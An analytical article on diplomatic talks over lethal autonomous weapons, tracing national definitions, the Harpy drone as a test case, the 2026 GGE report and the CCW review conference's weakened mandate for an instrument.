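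China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) built the five features into a scheme with two categories. Weapons that have all five are "unacceptable", and states could negotiate a ban on them. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with humanitarian law. China argued that a more general ban would harm legitimate defence, because autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate. The scheme resembles the ICRC's two tiers, but almost no weapons would fall into the first category, and each state would decide how to regulate its own weapons in the second.

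Lawfare interprets China's position as strategic ambiguity. In this interpretation, China gets credit for supporting a ban without restricting its own programmes, and its vagueness gives it time to see how the technology develops. China's support for banning only the use of autonomous weapons fits this interpretation well, since a state could still build and stockpile them under such a ban.

China may instead have meant the ban as a first step. States often find it easier to agree on the worst cases first, and the protocol on blinding lasers, which China used as its model, bans only use and transfer. In its 2022 paper, China described the features as "not limited to" those five and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted a slogan.

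China's later conduct fits the first reading somewhat better. China has not withdrawn its proposal for a ban, but it has done little to advance it. The 2022 paper would still ban only weapons with all five features. China's *Working paper* (2025) supported further talks in the CCW but did not repeat the call for a ban, and in September 2026 China's delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

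It also has a practical interest in where the line falls. China bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s.

### The Harpy under these definitions

The Harpy is autonomous under the US directive's definition, and in March 2026 the US delegation told the GGE that LAWS include loitering munitions, which states have used for decades.

The Harpy is not autonomous under the older British definition, because it cannot understand why its commander wants the radar destroyed or choose another way to achieve the same purpose.

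Russia's definition excludes the Harpy for a different reason. The Harpy acts without an operator after launch, but the definition does not cover munitions. A reusable drone that found the same radar, fired a missile at it and flew home would pose the same risk to anyone beside the antenna, yet it might meet the definition if Russia did not exclude it as an existing system.

Under the Chinese definition, the Harpy meets the first condition because it carries enough explosive to kill. It seems to meet the second because nobody intervenes after launch, but its crew has already programmed the types of radar it attacks. In March 2026 China asked whether setting such parameters counts as human intervention, and told the GGE that if it does, the weapon should not be classed as LAWS. It is also unclear whether the Harpy meets the third condition, because the drone can end its own mission but a crew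 without a radio link could not stop it. It clearly fails the last two conditions, because it attacks only certain radars and does not learn.

China proposed two categories for all autonomous weapons, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". The Harpy, one of the best-known examples, is not "unacceptable" under this scheme, but it is not plainly "acceptable" either, because that category requires people to be able to suspend the weapon at any time.

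In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a common description of LAWS, but it is not binding, so governments can keep their own definitions. A treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" as Russia, China or older British policy defines them would still allow Israel to sell the Harpy and China to launch it.

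## How the positions met in the treaty talks

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, at informal meetings of experts, and the GGE took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The review conference of December 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations. Kahn reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021) that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the opponents. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" and left open what kind of instrument it would be, according to the mandate as reproduced by the United Nations (2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the review conference in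 November then had to decide what to do with it.

### Whether existing law is enough

More than 100 states want new law because they think autonomous weapons raise problems that existing treaties do not address. The United States replied in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia, Israel and Britain have also defended existing law as sufficient. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the US paper and gives the fullest account of the conference's final document.

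The September report moved towards the American view. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists changes that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on. One narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. The text would therefore not cover a police force's use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime. Defenders of the change can fairly answer that the CCW covers weapons used in war, and that police weapons should be regulated elsewhere.

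The report includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but using such weapons is already illegal. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles.

### Which weapons the text covers

During the 2025 sessions, states argued over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, partly because the word appears in the group's title.

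The September report describes LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator, with potentially lethal results. It excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. This rules out the Javelin, whose gunner chooses the tank and when to fire. The description seems to cover the Harpy, whose crew chooses neither the individual radar nor the time of the dive, and probably also the Phalanx in automatic mode. The description is much closer to the US definition than to the Russian or Chinese one, but Russia still let it pass, perhaps because it is not binding.

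The final text also no longer refers to design and development. This suits a state that wants limits on how armies use autonomous weapons but none on what its laboratories build. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey asked the meeting to record that nothing in the report restricts legitimate research or requires states to share source code. However, engineers decide during development how a weapon recognises its targets and whether anyone can switch it off, and those choices are expensive to change once an army is using the weapon.

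### Human control in the September report

None of the five powers blocked the report, although it affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Israel had said that no legal rule requires human control in itself, but it could accept a text that treats control as a means of complying with the law.

According to the report, states should keep LAWS under responsible human command and control. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

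Human Rights Watch found that earlier drafts' references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations no longer appeared. On 26 September the Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, that US and Russian representatives had removed safeguards from the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, lists provisions on ethics and oversight among the deletions. One of the Post's sources called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch and NV both report that ethics language was removed. The adopted text keeps more on oversight than NV's summary suggests, since it still calls for human command and, where feasible, a way to stop the weapon.

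The ICRC noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The omission makes little difference for the Harpy, whose behaviour is simple, but it matters far more for a drone that has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of images. Limits on time and area would contain the damage such a drone could do, but its commander still would not know what it was going to hit.

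The best defence of the deletion is Israel's distinction between legal rules and qualities that help people follow them, such as predictability. Yet the United States wants reliable weapons for its own forces, since Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing before fielding. It presumably objects mainly to addressing reliability in an international text.

### Rival proposals for a mandate

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's reports. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude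 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding document. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it immediately, without waiting for ratifications. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty negotiations, dismissed the five-year timetable and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

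| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

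Britain, France and Germany took a middle course. On 22 October, France and Germany, but not Britain, were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The site's later summary, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), puts all three among the states that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted formal negotiations without wanting them to end in a treaty.

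China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China's position was more favorable than its request in September for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but it risked little by taking it while Russia and the United States were objecting. Before the conference began, Israel had opposed a timetable for binding rules.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's draft had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how its wording changed behind closed doors:

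- **Thursday evening, 19 November:** Square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
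- **Friday night:** This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text now read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether any of this would bind.
- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

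The conference adopted the result shortly before 5 a.m. Russia had reportedly objected to both phrases removed after 2 a.m. Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol would have committed the parties to seeking a binding text. Under the adopted wording, "elaborate", delegates may do the same work, but a state can spend two years drafting and then maintain that it never agreed to a treaty.

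### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The GGE must now write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that specifies how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should implement that law. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report to the parties is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The parties hold their annual meeting on 10–12 November.

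Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty, according to ABC News. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but thought that the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference, the group had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources".

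The new mandate is some progress because it requires the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate required only elements of one. It also sets a date by which the group must take a position on whether the instrument should be binding. However, the group adopts its report by consensus, so any party that dislikes the recommendation can block it. The timetable also gives delegates only 20 days over two years, and the seven states wanted more than that for 2027 alone.

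### The powers and the consensus rule

Campaigners blame Russia and the United States for the result. Another explanation is that a body in which any of 128 states can block a decision will fail whoever its members are. Two years earlier, Varella (2024) complained of "minority rule" in the GGE in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*.

The CCW's recent record supports this second explanation. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two meetings about mines and unexploded munitions ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to close that slot if any state complained that they were being political.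 Russia was targeting the European Union, which speaks as an observer and often uses its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The dispute was unrelated to autonomous weapons, but it carried over into the review conference, which met informally all week and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The consensus rule blocks an agreement only if a party chooses to use it. The same convention adopted a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, when no party was determined to stop them.

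Russia and the United States also behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while US delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States and Britain had both criticised Russia's demands about observers. In Løvold's account, supporters gave up the word "protocol" to win over both powers, and then gave up "negotiate" to satisfy Russia.

Without Russia, the conference might well have agreed to negotiate something, but probably not a binding protocol, because the United States opposed one and Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the three European powers preferred a non-binding agreement. Majority voting would have changed more, since by September 70 parties, over half the total, supported negotiations. A majority could have opened talks and adopted a text, but it could not have made the outvoted states ratify the treaty.

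### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show where states stand when none of them has a veto. In December 2023, the United States and Britain voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China abstained again, and Britain did not vote against it.

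The United States shifted its position after the administration changed in 2025. It had backed a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one the next year, saying it risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Fewer countries have backed a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be legally binding, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. Løvold put the number of countries backing a treaty at 130 in October, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the November conference.

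### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty have taken negotiations outside the CCW before. In 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked a CCW review conference for a mandate to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions, in a paper reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. They did not get the mandate, and Norway opened separate talks, known as the Oslo Process, in February 2007. States agreed on a ban in May 2008. Four of the six sponsors were among the seven that asked for a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2026.

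The main objection is that such a treaty would not bind the states that matter most. Japan argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology to be effective. Three of its neighbours, Russia, China and North Korea, did not vote for the October resolution. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states drew a similar conclusion about landmines. They left the 1997 ban in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

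Supporters reply that a ban can change the behaviour of states outside it by making a weapon disreputable. The evidence from landmines is mixed. The United States never joined the ban and has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, but that restraint began six years before the treaty, and in 2024 it agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons, which may be harder to recognise than mines because the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may lie in its software. But a treaty could bind many of the countries that buy these weapons, giving exporters such as Israel a commercial reason to offer versions that comply.

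China (2025) calls the CCW's role "irreplaceable", so it would be unlikely to follow the talks elsewhere. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI directly in Shenzhen in November 2026, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep it "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments keep to it, "involved" could mean approving each target or merely launching the weapon.

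Those who favour a separate treaty disagree about when to begin. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, expects a new Oslo Process to depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act if the CCW produces little (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Waiting would leave the major powers a chance to join a protocol adopted by consensus, but it would also give armies two more years to buy weapons that a later treaty would prohibit.
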